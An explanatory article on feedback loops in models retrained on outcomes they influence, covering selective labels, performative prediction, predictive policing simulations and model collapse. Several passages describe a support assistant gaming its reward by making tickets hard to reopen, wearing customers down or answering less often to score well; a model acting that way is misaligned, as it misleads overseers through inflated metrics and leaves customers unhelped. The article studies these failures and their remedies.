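# Feedback loops and proxy gaming in models retrained on outcomes they influence

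## How a model comes to learn from its own effects

In machine learning, a feedback loop occurs when a model's outputs affect the data that later versions of the model learn from. For example, a bank's credit model helps decide who gets a loan, and the bank later trains a new model on how those loans turned out. A news app picks stories, records which ones readers click, and trains on those clicks. These loops can improve a model, but they can also raise its measured success while the people it serves do no better, or do worse. The measurements alone don't always show which has happened.

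A *model* is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers rather than on hand-written rules. It takes an input, such as a customer's message, and returns a prediction, a decision or a text. *Training* adjusts the numbers so that the outputs score better on a body of data. Often each example in the data carries a *label*, the answer the model should have given. *Reinforcement learning* instead scores the model's behaviour with a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. A model together with the procedure that updates it is a *learner*. Without updates, a model can still affect the world but cannot learn from those effects.

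The *data distribution* describes how often each kind of input occurs and which outcomes tend to go with it. Training methods usually assume that this distribution stays the same or changes for reasons independent of the model. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) uses the term "repeated machine learning" for systems that break this assumption because their input data depend partly on their own earlier predictions.

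### The retraining cycle

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support assistant. A customer opens a ticket, and the assistant replies and closes it. The assistant earns a reward of 1 if nobody reopens the ticket within seven days and 0 otherwise. The *retraining cycle* goes as follows.

1. The shop releases a version of the assistant to its customers.
2. The assistant acts. It answers some tickets and passes others to human staff.
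3. Software logs what follows, or at least the part of it that reaches the ticket system.
4. After seven days a script turns each log entry into a reward.
5. Training adjusts the model so that replies like the rewarded ones become more likely.
6. The shop tests the new version and decides whether to use it. The tests and the decision together form the *release gate*.
7. The new version replaces the old one, and its replies start to fill the next log.

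Step 4 looks clerical, but a lot hangs on it. The shop wants solved problems and counts quiet tickets. A measured quantity that stands in for what a system's makers want is a *proxy*, and everything downstream of step 4 works on the proxy alone. The seven-day window also limits the pace. A shop that updates its assistant every night must either train on tickets that are a week old or switch to a faster and probably cruder measure. (Some products get their feedback much sooner: Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours for a coding assistant.)

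Companies do run support desks this way. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how 40 human support workers at Airbnb chose between two suggested replies while serving customers, said whether they would use the one they preferred, and flagged missing knowledge. The record covered more than 5,000 cases, and the time between model updates fell from three months to weeks. The conversion step affected the training data there too, because a filter built on a language model removed 34.5% of the examples before the reply-writing model was trained.

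The software company Intercom is closer to the imaginary shop than Airbnb, whose workers judged the replies directly. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* explains that Intercom charges $0.99 for a "resolution" when a customer confirms that its support agent, Fin, has helped, or leaves after an answer without asking for more. This includes customers who leave frustrated, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands over to a person. If the customer returns to the same conversation later, Intercom drops the charge. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom had trained Fin's new model by reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes, for a service that handles over two million conversations a week. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* describes the arrangement as a "flywheel" for training further models. VentureBeat reported that the training also covered how to tell a solved problem from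 a customer who is still annoyed, so the training reward may not match the billing rule.

To find out whether a new version is better, companies commonly run an *A/B test*: they assign users at random to the old or the new version over the same days and compare the results. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) reports an A/B test of a support agent at the company T-Tech, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The share of conversations that closed without a human operator was 63.3% with the old scripted bot and 80.8% with the new agent. A closed conversation doesn't necessarily mean a solved problem, so the study also measured repeat contact within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, since a holiday rush affects both groups alike, but it doesn't improve the measure being compared. If T-Tech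 had looked only at closures, an agent that wore customers down until they gave up could have appeared better than the old bot.

### Four failures at one support desk

An example with invented numbers helps distinguish the possible failures. Each week the shop's customers open 1,000 tickets, 800 of them easy and 200 hard. The assistant solves 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, 800 in all. The example first assumes that customers reopen every unsolved ticket and no others. The assistant then scores 80%, which is the true share of tickets it solves.

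Now suppose the assistant passes 150 of the hard tickets to human staff. Only the tickets it closes itself earn a reward, so the record shrinks to 850 tickets, of which it solved 740, and its score rises to 87%. Passing them on may well have been the right decision, but the next version trains on 50 hard tickets a week instead of 200, and the record doesn't show how the assistant would have done on the other 150. Researchers use the term *selective labels* for data like this, which include outcomes only for the cases that the model or its users chose to act on. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) gives the standard examples. Lenders observe repayment only for people who got a loan, and employers observe skills only for candidates they hired.

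An assistant can also alter the outcome it predicts. Suppose it correctly predicts that hard tickets are likely to be reopened, so it ends its replies to them by inviting the customer to write again if anything is unclear. Of the 80 customers whose hard problem it did solve, 40 write back just to check. Reopened hard tickets rise from 120 to 160, and the overall score falls to 76%, although the answers are as good as before. The prediction that hard tickets will be reopened also appears more accurate than it would have without the invitation. This influence of a prediction on its own outcome, once someone acts on it, is called *performativity*. Training on this record would push the next version to stop offering the invitation, even though customers were using it. Pagan and colleagues cite a more harmful case, in which a lender charges a risky borrower a higher interest rate and the higher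 rate makes default more likely.

The customers can also change. If half of those with hard problems get frustrated and leave, the shop receives 900 tickets a week, the assistant solves 760 of them, and the score rises to 84% even though no answer has improved. A *self-induced shift* is a change in the data caused by the learner's own behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can do better either by getting better at prediction or by ending up with users who are easier to predict.

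When some users leave a platform, their departure can lead others to leave. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one more interested in a certain item than the other. Users who did not get the recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was then larger. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89. Both behaviors were assumptions of the simulation, so the result doesn't measure how often real platforms lose users this way, but it does show that a group can shrink this way even when the two groups start nearly equal in size.

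The remaining failure changes neither the customers nor their problems. Suppose the assistant closes each ticket with a note that further questions need a new ticket, and half of the 200 customers with unsolved problems either open one or give up. The score rises to 90%, but the number of problems solved is still 800. This is *proxy gaming*, also known as reward hacking, which means raising the proxy in ways that do not help, or that harm, what it stands for. It can happen without a hidden button. A poster on Intercom's user forum, in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), noted that the deduction for reopened conversations catches only customers who return to the same thread, and misses anyone who sends an email three days later. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a check in which a language model judges whether the customer's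 request was really met, but one person's visits over several channels still count as separate interactions. Neither page is evidence that an assistant has exploited this gap, but a model rewarded on such a count could do so.

| What happens in the week | Tickets in the record | Problems the assistant solved | Tickets that stay closed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 80% |
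| It passes 150 hard tickets to staff | 850 | 740 | 740 | 87% |
| It invites customers with hard problems to write again | 1,000 | 800 | 760 | 76% |
| Half of the customers with hard problems have left | 900 | 760 | 760 | 84% |
| It makes tickets hard to reopen | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 90% |

A manager who sees only the last column would be pleased with three of the changes and worried about the fourth, which is the only one customers liked. The remedies also differ. To counter selective labels, the shop can still send the assistant a random sample of hard tickets. To measure the effect of the invitation, it can leave the invitation out for some customers at random. It can detect departures by counting customers as well as tickets, and proxy gaming by phoning a few customers to ask whether their problem went away. Real cases combine these problems. For example, customers who can't reopen a ticket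 are also more likely to leave.

Proxy gaming, in which a model exploits the measure its makers set for it, differs from cases where people exploit a model's rule. Pagan and colleagues use the term "adversarial feedback loops" for the latter, such as when an applicant opens extra credit lines to get a better rating from a lender's model.

### Drift from outside, and tests that stay put

Many changes have nothing to do with the model. If the shop launches a complicated new product and hard tickets double to 400 out of 1,000, the assistant's score drops to 70%, but it would have received the same tickets even if it had been installed that morning. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash-prediction system trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes "performative drift", which the deployed model causes,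 from "intrinsic drift", which has other sources, and adds that one stream of data can contain both.

Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs *covariate shift* (more hard tickets, fewer beginners), and they call it *concept shift* when the same input starts to lead to a different outcome. Either shift can come from outside events or from the model itself, and the data can look the same in both cases. Finding the cause requires a comparison with a world without the model. The closest a company can get is a *holdout group* of randomly chosen customers who stay on an older version or deal only with human staff. A difficult new product would bring hard tickets from both groups, but if difficult customers disappear only from the group using the new assistant, the assistant is the likely cause.

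A common check for drift can miss a feedback loop. Engineers compare a model's predictions with observed outcomes and investigate any gap, but a prediction that brings about its own outcome leaves no gap to investigate.

Gaming a fixed *benchmark* (a set of stored tasks with a scoring rule) is a more familiar problem. Stoianov and colleagues tested their agents on 500 past conversations and measured how many of the written answers contained unsupported claims. They saw that an agent could score well on this by answering less often, so they also reported how often it met the customer's need. An agent that exploited the first measure would have been gaming a proxy, but the 500 conversations would have stayed the same and could have been reused with a better scoring rule. Live customers change their behavior in response to the agent. They learn to phone instead, begin every message by demanding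 a human, or stop coming, and the next version trains on the conversations that remain.

### Direct and hidden loops

Engineers at Google described the problem in 2015, well before chatbots made it common. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, lists feedback loops among the reasons machine-learning systems are cheap to build but expensive to maintain. The team wrote that live systems that update over time often influence their own behaviour, which makes it hard to predict before a model's release what it will do. These loops are hardest to notice when they work slowly, which can happen when the model is updated infrequently.

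In a *direct feedback loop*, a model influences which data it is later trained on, as the assistant does when it passes on hard tickets. The standard solution is a bandit algorithm, which deliberately uses some of its choices to try options whose value it does not yet know. Sculley and colleagues doubted that such algorithms would scale to the number of options in real products. They suggested adding some randomness to the model's choices or isolating part of the data from its influence.

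A *hidden feedback loop* arises when two systems influence each other indirectly, through their effects on the world. On a shopping page, one model might choose the products and another the reviews beside them. Improving either one changes what people click, which changes the other's data. The two systems can belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues mention two investment firms whose stock-market models react to each other's trades, including trades caused by bugs. At the support desk, the second system could be the software that plans staffing. The assistant closes more tickets, the planner schedules fewer people, the phone queue grows, and fewer dissatisfied customers get through to reopen their tickets. The assistant's score rises, but its team would not find the reason in its logs, because the cause is in another team's system.

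A feedback loop is not bad in itself. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a recommender initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, and the loop corrected the error as new clicks came in. (Engineers call a loop "positive" if it amplifies a change and "negative" if it dampens one, regardless of whether the effect is desirable.) The clearest example, from Krueger and colleagues, is a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. When a driver brakes in response and avoids the crash, the warning has made the model's prediction false and changed its data. Preventing crashes is the purpose of the system, whereas a shop's support assistant is not meant to lose difficult customers. Even a beneficial loop needs care at the next update. If the log omits the warnings, a new version could learn that the most dangerous moments on the road were safe.

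## When the model selects or writes its own training data

Training data can mislead a model even when the world it describes stays the same. The model may decide which borrowers or streets are recorded, which leaves out some true outcomes. It may also write some of the entries, which adds labels and text that no person produced.

### Outcomes that nobody records

A lender has repayment records only for the applicants it approved. It rejected the others because it expected them to be worse risks, so the two groups are unlikely to be alike, which makes the problem of selective labels worse.

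Suppose 100 people hand in identical loan applications. A loan officer talks to each of them, approves 60 and rejects 40. Of the 60, 54 repay. Only 20 of the other 40 would have repaid, because the officer noticed something in the conversations that wasn't on the form. A model trained only on forms and repayments will learn that people with this form repay 90% of the time, when the true figure for all 100 is 74%. If the bank then replaces the officer with the model, the model approves everyone and the bank loses money unexpectedly.

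At least the bank finds out. When a model is too optimistic about some kind of applicant, the loans go bad and the next version trains on the defaults. When it is too pessimistic, the bank turns those people away and no later record can contradict the model. Retraining therefore tends to correct undue optimism and preserve undue pessimism. (A recommender system has the same blind spot about films it never shows, and at Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, the training data for a time left out some of the assistant's failures.)

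Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a model would do better than the people it might replace. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied this with bail decisions, where courts can observe whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge released that defendant. Their method, *contraction*, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100, all with known outcomes, and a stricter judge releases 80. To test a model, the researcher removes the 10 of those 90 that the model rates as riskiest, then counts how many of the remaining 80 failed to appear and compares that with the count for the stricter judge's 80. If courts assign cases to judges at random, the two groups of 80 come from similar sets of defendants, so the researcher can compare them without guessing what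 the jailed defendants would have done.

The method can't assess a model that would release more than 90 defendants, and it works best when the model agrees with the lenient judge about the 10 who stayed in jail. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The problem arises in medicine because doctors decide which patients to test for a disease, and a model that predicts test results can learn only from those patients, as Garg, Balachandar and Pierson point out in their slides.

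*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) shows that a model trained on selective labels can reverse the prejudices of whoever did the selecting, as well as copy them. If police officers search one group of pedestrians on the slightest suspicion, they might find contraband in 5% of those searches. If they search another group only on strong suspicion, they might find it in 20%. A model trained on the search results would then rate the first group as less likely to carry contraband, because it learns the rate of finds per search. A model that learns from the total number of finds, regardless of the number of searches, errs in the other direction.

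### Patrols that follow past finds

Predictive policing software uses past incidents to suggest where police should patrol. One product, PredPol, relied on counts of recorded incidents, including those that officers discovered while patrolling where the software had sent them. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this feedback with an urn containing a red ball for each recorded incident in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day someone draws a ball to decide where the only officer will go, then puts it back. If the officer finds an incident, they add another ball of the same colour. The basic model assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which is a favourable assumption for the software.

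Let officers find an incident on 12% of patrols in A and 10% of patrols in B, and let the record start with ten finds from each. The first 100 patrols split about evenly and produce 6 finds in A and 5 in B, so A supplies 54.5% of the new finds. That is the right answer, 12/22, but the patrols follow the record and the record now leans towards A. Once A holds 54.5% of the record, it supplies 59% of the next finds. In general, if A's share of the record is p, its share of the next finds is

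12p / (12p + 10(1 − p)),

which is larger than p whenever p lies between 0 and 1. The record keeps tilting until A's share reaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that this is the long-run result for any difference in crime rates, however small. With rates of 10% and 11%, the patrols still all end up in the second district.

It can take a very long time to get there. In percentage terms, A's part of the record grows 1.2 times as fast as B's, but the old finds stay in the record and slow the shift, so the force would need about 50 million patrols before A held 90% of it. If the force kept only 100 finds, deleting an old one at random whenever it logged a new one, A would reach 90% after about 11,000 patrols. Real systems do discard old data. Ensign and colleagues, for example, trained PredPol on the previous 180 days.

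Even when two districts have equal crime rates, each one's share of the recorded finds settles at a random level that depends on the first few finds. If the record starts with one find from each district, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

For a more realistic test, the team used data on Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had compiled in 2016 from police records and estimates of drug use based on public-health surveys. Police had recorded 609 incidents in the district with the most, 379 in the second-highest and 7 in a randomly chosen district. Estimated daily drug-use incidents in these districts were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36. The first district therefore had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the random one, although its estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high.

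If patrols had been assigned in proportion to estimated drug use, the top district would have received 56.7% of them when paired with the runner-up and 61% when paired with the random district. In 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days each, the urn model, with a little forgetting, ended up sending every patrol to the top district in both comparisons. The team then ran 300 year-long simulations of PredPol's own prediction model. Its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right proportions.

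Residents also report crime to the police, whether or not an officer is in their district, and these reports greatly reduce the error. If residents of A and B report incidents at the same 12% and 10% rates, and the model gives equal weight to these reports and to incidents that officers find, A's share settles at 56.8%, close to the correct 54.5%. Reports also reduced the error in the Oakland simulations but did not eliminate it. However, Ensign and colleagues assumed that residents report crime at its true rate regardless of how heavily police patrol their street, and they suspected that this assumption made the results look too good.

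All of these results come from simulations that use survey estimates in place of true crime levels. They show how a feedback loop can arise even when officers are honest and their logs are accurate, but they don't measure how much any city misdirected its patrols.

### Weighting and random exploration

In the urn model, if A gets 90 of every 100 patrols, officers make 10.8 finds in A and 1 in B, so A appears to have 92% of the crime. *Importance weighting* corrects this by counting each find as one divided by the probability of the visit that produced it. The weighted finds are 10.8/0.9 = 12 in A and 1/0.1 = 10 in B, so A's share is 12/22, or about 55%. Any other split of the patrols gives the same result, as long as both districts get some, because the number of visits cancels out. Survey statisticians have used a version of this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952 to correct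 for groups that were more likely than others to end up in a sample.

Ensign and colleagues used a variant that discards some finds. With patrols split 90 to 10, it keeps a find from A 10% of the time and a find from B 90% of the time, which leaves 1.08 finds from A and 0.9 from B for every 100 patrols, again a ratio of 12 to 10. A police force could discard finds this way without access to the software's code, because only the input data change. In the simulations, PredPol's predictions then stayed near the right ratio, although they were still noisy.

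The method makes the estimates noisier. Discarding throws away five out of six finds in this example, while weighting keeps them all but relies heavily on the few from district B. If B gets a tenth of 1,000 patrols, officers make about ten finds there, give or take three. Each counts ten times, so the estimate for B is 100, give or take 30, and that error is larger than the true gap between the districts (120 against 100). If B gets only 1% of the patrols, each find counts 100 times, and the estimate is most likely to be 0, 100 or 200.

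Going to B more often than the model recommends would help by providing more data from there. This is called *random exploration*. A bank can do the same by lending to a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise reject and counting each of them 20 times in the training data.

Exploration costs money because it means making decisions that the model predicts will be bad. Say the bank earns $100 on a loan that is repaid and loses $600 on one that isn't. If it lends to 100 applicants it would have rejected and 75 repay, it loses $7,500 and learns that the model was right. If 90 repay, it makes $3,000 and has found a group of customers it had been turning away. Some learning methods set the amount of exploration by weighing losses now against better decisions later. In other fields, no amount may be acceptable. A court can't release defendants it believes to be dangerous just to improve its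 data. Contraction is attractive in such cases because it uses the variation that already exists when judges disagree.

No weighting can correct for an action that nobody ever tries, since the weight would be one divided by zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is the usual situation. The standard corrections assume that every case had some chance of selection, but some people would be turned down by every expert, so their outcomes never appear in the data.

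Weighting also fails when the people who made the decisions knew something that isn't in the record. In the loan example, all 100 forms were identical and the officer approved 60, so each approved loan would get the same weight of 100/60. The estimate stays at 90%, well above the true 74%. An exact answer requires assuming that recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case had a real chance of selection. When decision-makers act on unrecorded information, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range. For the 100 applicants, a simple version of such a range runs from 54%, if none of the rejected 40 would have repaid, to 94%, if all of them would have.

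Methods are still improving. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new techniques that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed and demonstrated on real criminal-justice decisions. As with bail in 2017, the underlying difficulty is that the data for judging a new system come from the system it is supposed to improve on.

### When outputs come back as labels

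A model can also produce data that later models are trained on. Suppose a photo site offers automatic tags, some users accept them, and the site later trains a new tagging model on everything its users have posted. The new model then learns partly from the old one's guesses. Google's researchers worried about this with their translation system and began to watermark its output so they could recognise it when collecting text from the web. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) mention this case and investigate when such a loop makes a model's biases worse.

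A model that tags individual photos more accurately can still distort its successor's training data more. For example, a set of photos might show women in hospital uniform, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. The most accurate strategy is to tag every photo "nurse", which is right 67% of the time, but those tags overrepresent nurses in the data the next model trains on. Tagging a random two thirds of the photos "nurse" and the rest "doctor" is right only 56% of the time, but it keeps the original proportions.

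Taori and Hashimoto turn this into a condition for stability. They call a learner *consistently calibrated* if the bias of its outputs differs from the bias of its training data by no more than a small amount, δ, whatever the labels in the data are. Each round adds m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. The total bias that the loop adds then never exceeds

δ × (m + k)/m.

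Suppose the model supplies 80% of the new labels and the data have drifted b points from the human level. The model's labels are off by up to b + δ and the human labels are not off, so the new batch is off by up to 0.8 × (b + δ). The drift stops growing when this equals b, which happens at b = 4δ, and a model trained on those data is then off by up to 5δ. This limit falls to 2δ if people supply half of the labels, and there is no limit if they supply none. The condition also assumes that the model influences only the labels and that people keep taking the same kinds of photos.

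Experiments mostly supported this. In the first experiment, half of the training images showed dogs. The team added 5,000 images a round for 90 rounds and retrained the classifier from scratch each time. The share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy improved in both cases because there was more training data.

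The second experiment went much worse. It used photos of activities such as cooking, in categories where about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people in these categories as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when most of the new labels were machine-written and 95% when half were. Bias also grew in the categories with mostly men. Of the roughly 27-point rise from 70% to 97%, 20 points came from the first model, before any feedback. More human labels would have made little difference by then, but testing the first model against its training data would have caught most of the problem.

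For text, the outcome depended on how the model chose its words. Sampling picks words at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, while beam search looks for the most probable sentence. Taori and Hashimoto had the language model GPT-2 complete sentences for 13 rounds and counted quotation marks, because its repetitive passages often contained many of them. With a form of sampling, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per text. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was above the formula's limit. The formula used the first model's error to estimate δ, and that estimate can be too low. The researchers reduced the beam-search figure to 0.8 by training the model until it nearly memorised its examples, but this ruined its ability to predict new text, so the result is more useful as evidence for the theory than as a practical remedy.

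### The dispute over model collapse

Taori and Hashimoto kept the original human data and added new human labels every round. The best-known result in this field comes from a harsher test, in which each model trains only on the previous model's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines *model collapse* as a process in which generated data pollute the next model's training set, until the models no longer represent the original data accurately. Rare cases disappear first. Later models produce output that looks little like the original data and often has much less variety.

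Models trained on their own output lose rare topics mainly by chance. If one sentence in 1,000 concerns some unusual topic, a sample of 1,000 sentences will miss that topic 37% of the time. A model that perfectly copies a sample without the topic will never generate a sentence about it, and neither will its successors. After five rounds of sampling and perfect copying, there is a 73% chance that the topic has disappeared. Real models add further errors because they can't represent the data exactly and because training is imperfect.

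Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, trained the next version on those continuations, and repeated the process. They measured *perplexity*, or how badly a model predicts real text. The first version scored 34. In versions trained with no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

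The runs that kept 10% of the original data also trained for twice as long, so that data may not account for the whole difference. The team also generated text with beam search, which Taori and Hashimoto had found to be the less stable method. When the team penalised repeated phrases to check whether repetition explained the collapse, the models got worse.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. They trained series of small language models on short children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, errors on test stories rose with every round. When the new stories joined the old ones, errors stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the team ran another version with only generated stories but equally many of them. Performance still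 declined, though more slowly. (The original stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data here were synthetic.)

Models that generate molecules gave similar results. With pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The error kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

The team also calculated the squared error of a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Every round adds fresh noise. If each dataset replaces the last, all of that noise stays in the model, and the error after n rounds is n times the first model's. If the data accumulate, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the total when they are added, so their noise has 1/i of the effect on the model and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error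 stays below about 1.64 times the first model's, however many rounds there are. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Round | Newest generated data only | Generated data only, but more each round | Real and generated data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A model trained on ten rounds' worth of *real* data would have an error of only about 0.1. The error with accumulation, shown in the last column, is about 15 times larger. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would have given, and by that standard the accumulating model has collapsed.

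Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on collapse and found eight definitions of it. Two teams had even disagreed about the same graph, in which an image generator's errors doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, and the other called it evidence that accumulation prevents collapse. Schaeffer had worked on the accumulation study and so was not neutral, but the point about definitions has held up. *Context Collapse* (2026) still lists all eight without choosing between them.

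The paper also predicts what will happen to models trained on web-scale data, where old text remains available and developers keep improving their filters. Error will not grow catastrophically or without limit, but models will lose rare cases, though the paper leaves the extent and speed of that loss unknown. Both predictions can hold because rare cases can disappear long before everything collapses into a single repeated item. In the simple sampling process above, full collapse takes longer for larger and more varied datasets. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that it would take trillions of models for the text of the web, but an unusual topic can disappear after one.

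Later work has narrowed the disagreement about accumulation. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied models fitted by choosing the settings that make the training data most probable. They proved that if the family of possible models is smooth enough and each round contains enough samples, the error stays small however many rounds pass, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. The required sample size grows only very slowly with the number of rounds. But they also showed that keeping all the original data isn't enough in general, by constructing families in which the first model is excellent and the second can fail badly. They think neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately, though they didn't prove this.

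Several papers examine how much real data a model needs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on generated data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that, for a common type of image generator, a 10% share of fresh real data in each round was too little to stop errors from building up. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reports a more favourable result from simulations with simple frequency tables. Even when the real share fell quickly, the final estimates were better than the first ones as long as the sample size grew as the cube of the round number. When samples grow this fast, the number of real examples can rise even as their share falls.

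Data selection can also interact with machine-written data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites new evidence that biased selection of samples speeds up collapse, and examines whether machine-written labels can cause an automatic filter to drop important inputs before they reach the final model.

The reassuring forecast applies only in part to the online shop's support assistant. Schaeffer and colleagues were considering the initial training of large models on web data. A shop that updates its assistant every night on last week's tickets and discards older ones is closer to the experiments in which new data replace old. Unlike in those experiments, though, real customers write the questions and react to the answers. Barzilai and Shamir cite several studies in which even a little real-world feedback greatly reduced the risk of collapse. The shop could also save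 human staff's replies to hard tickets and include them in every update, giving the next version human-written examples of the problems it encounters least.

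## When predictions change outcomes: does retraining settle, and on what?

Selective labels and machine-written text distort the record of the world without changing the world itself. Predictions can also change the world, and economists argued about this long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast with enough authority would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, that at least one forecast will still come true after publication, as long as outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents Simon's argument as a drawing. The bottom of a square shows the forecast, from 0 to 1, and the side shows the outcome it causes. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet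 the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

A forecast can be accurate and still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose depositors read a forecast of their bank's chance of failing before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the failure rate would match the forecast only if the forecast were 2%, 50% or 98%. A forecaster who keeps revising towards the observed failure rate could end up at 2% after starting a little below 50%, or at 98% after starting a little above. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome is about 0.02 either way, but at 98% nearly all the banks fail.

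### A model and the data it produces

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. They write θ for the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once someone releases that model. A *loss* ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on an example z. The *performative risk* is a model's average loss on the data that its own release produces:

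PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z from D(θ).

θ appears twice here, because a different model makes different predictions and also brings about different data.

A *stable point* is a model that fits the data from its own release better than any other model would, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest performative risk. Its risk can't be higher than that of a stable point, but it is much harder to recognise, because a company can check stability using only its current data but would have to know how every other model would perform after release to check optimality. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data give no reason to change the model even when one with lower performative risk exists.

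Perdomo and colleagues study an idealised form of retraining, *repeated risk minimisation*. The company releases a model, collects plenty of data from D(θ), releases the model that best fits those data, and repeats the process.

### When retraining settles

Whether retraining settles depends mainly on how strongly outcomes respond to predictions. For example, a website might estimate prices for houses that sell for $100,000 plus half of its estimate. If its first estimate is zero and each later estimate equals the latest sale price, the next estimates are $100,000, $150,000 and $175,000, and they approach $200,000, where estimate and price agree. If buyers add the whole estimate instead of half, the estimate rises by $100,000 each time and never settles. If they add one and a half times the estimate, the next estimates are $100,000, $250,000 and $475,000, and the increases keep growing.

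The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues turns this into a general condition. Retraining converges to a single stable point, from any starting model, if

ε < γ/β.

*Sensitivity*, ε, limits how much the data change in response to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. (The distance between distributions is the smallest average distance one would have to move the examples to turn one distribution into the other.) *Strong convexity*, γ, means that the loss, graphed over the possible models, is a bowl whose slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom. *Smoothness*, β, means that the slope changes by at most β when the example or the model moves one unit. For the house prices with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the theorem requires prices to react by less than one dollar per dollar of change in the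 predicted price.

The proof takes four short steps.

1. Take two models a distance d apart. Their data are at most εd apart.
2. By smoothness, the slope of the average loss at any given model differs between the two datasets by at most βεd.
3. The slope is zero at the model that fits the first dataset best. On the second dataset, the slope at that same model is therefore at most βεd.
4. In a bowl with curvature γ, a point with such a small slope lies within βεd/γ of the bottom, which is the best model for the second dataset.

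If two models are a distance d apart, one round of retraining therefore leaves them at most (εβ/γ)d apart. When εβ/γ is less than 1, repeated retraining brings all models closer together, and they converge to the same stable point wherever they start. After t rounds, a model's distance from that point is at most (εβ/γ)^t times its initial distance.

Perdomo and colleagues show that each condition is needed by constructing an example in which retraining fails without it. The most surprising example removes strong convexity. If the loss is a sloping straight line instead of a bowl, the best model is always at one end of the allowed range, and a tiny change in the data can reverse the slope and move the best model to the other end. Retraining then jumps back and forth between 1 and −1, even when the data react extremely weakly to the model.

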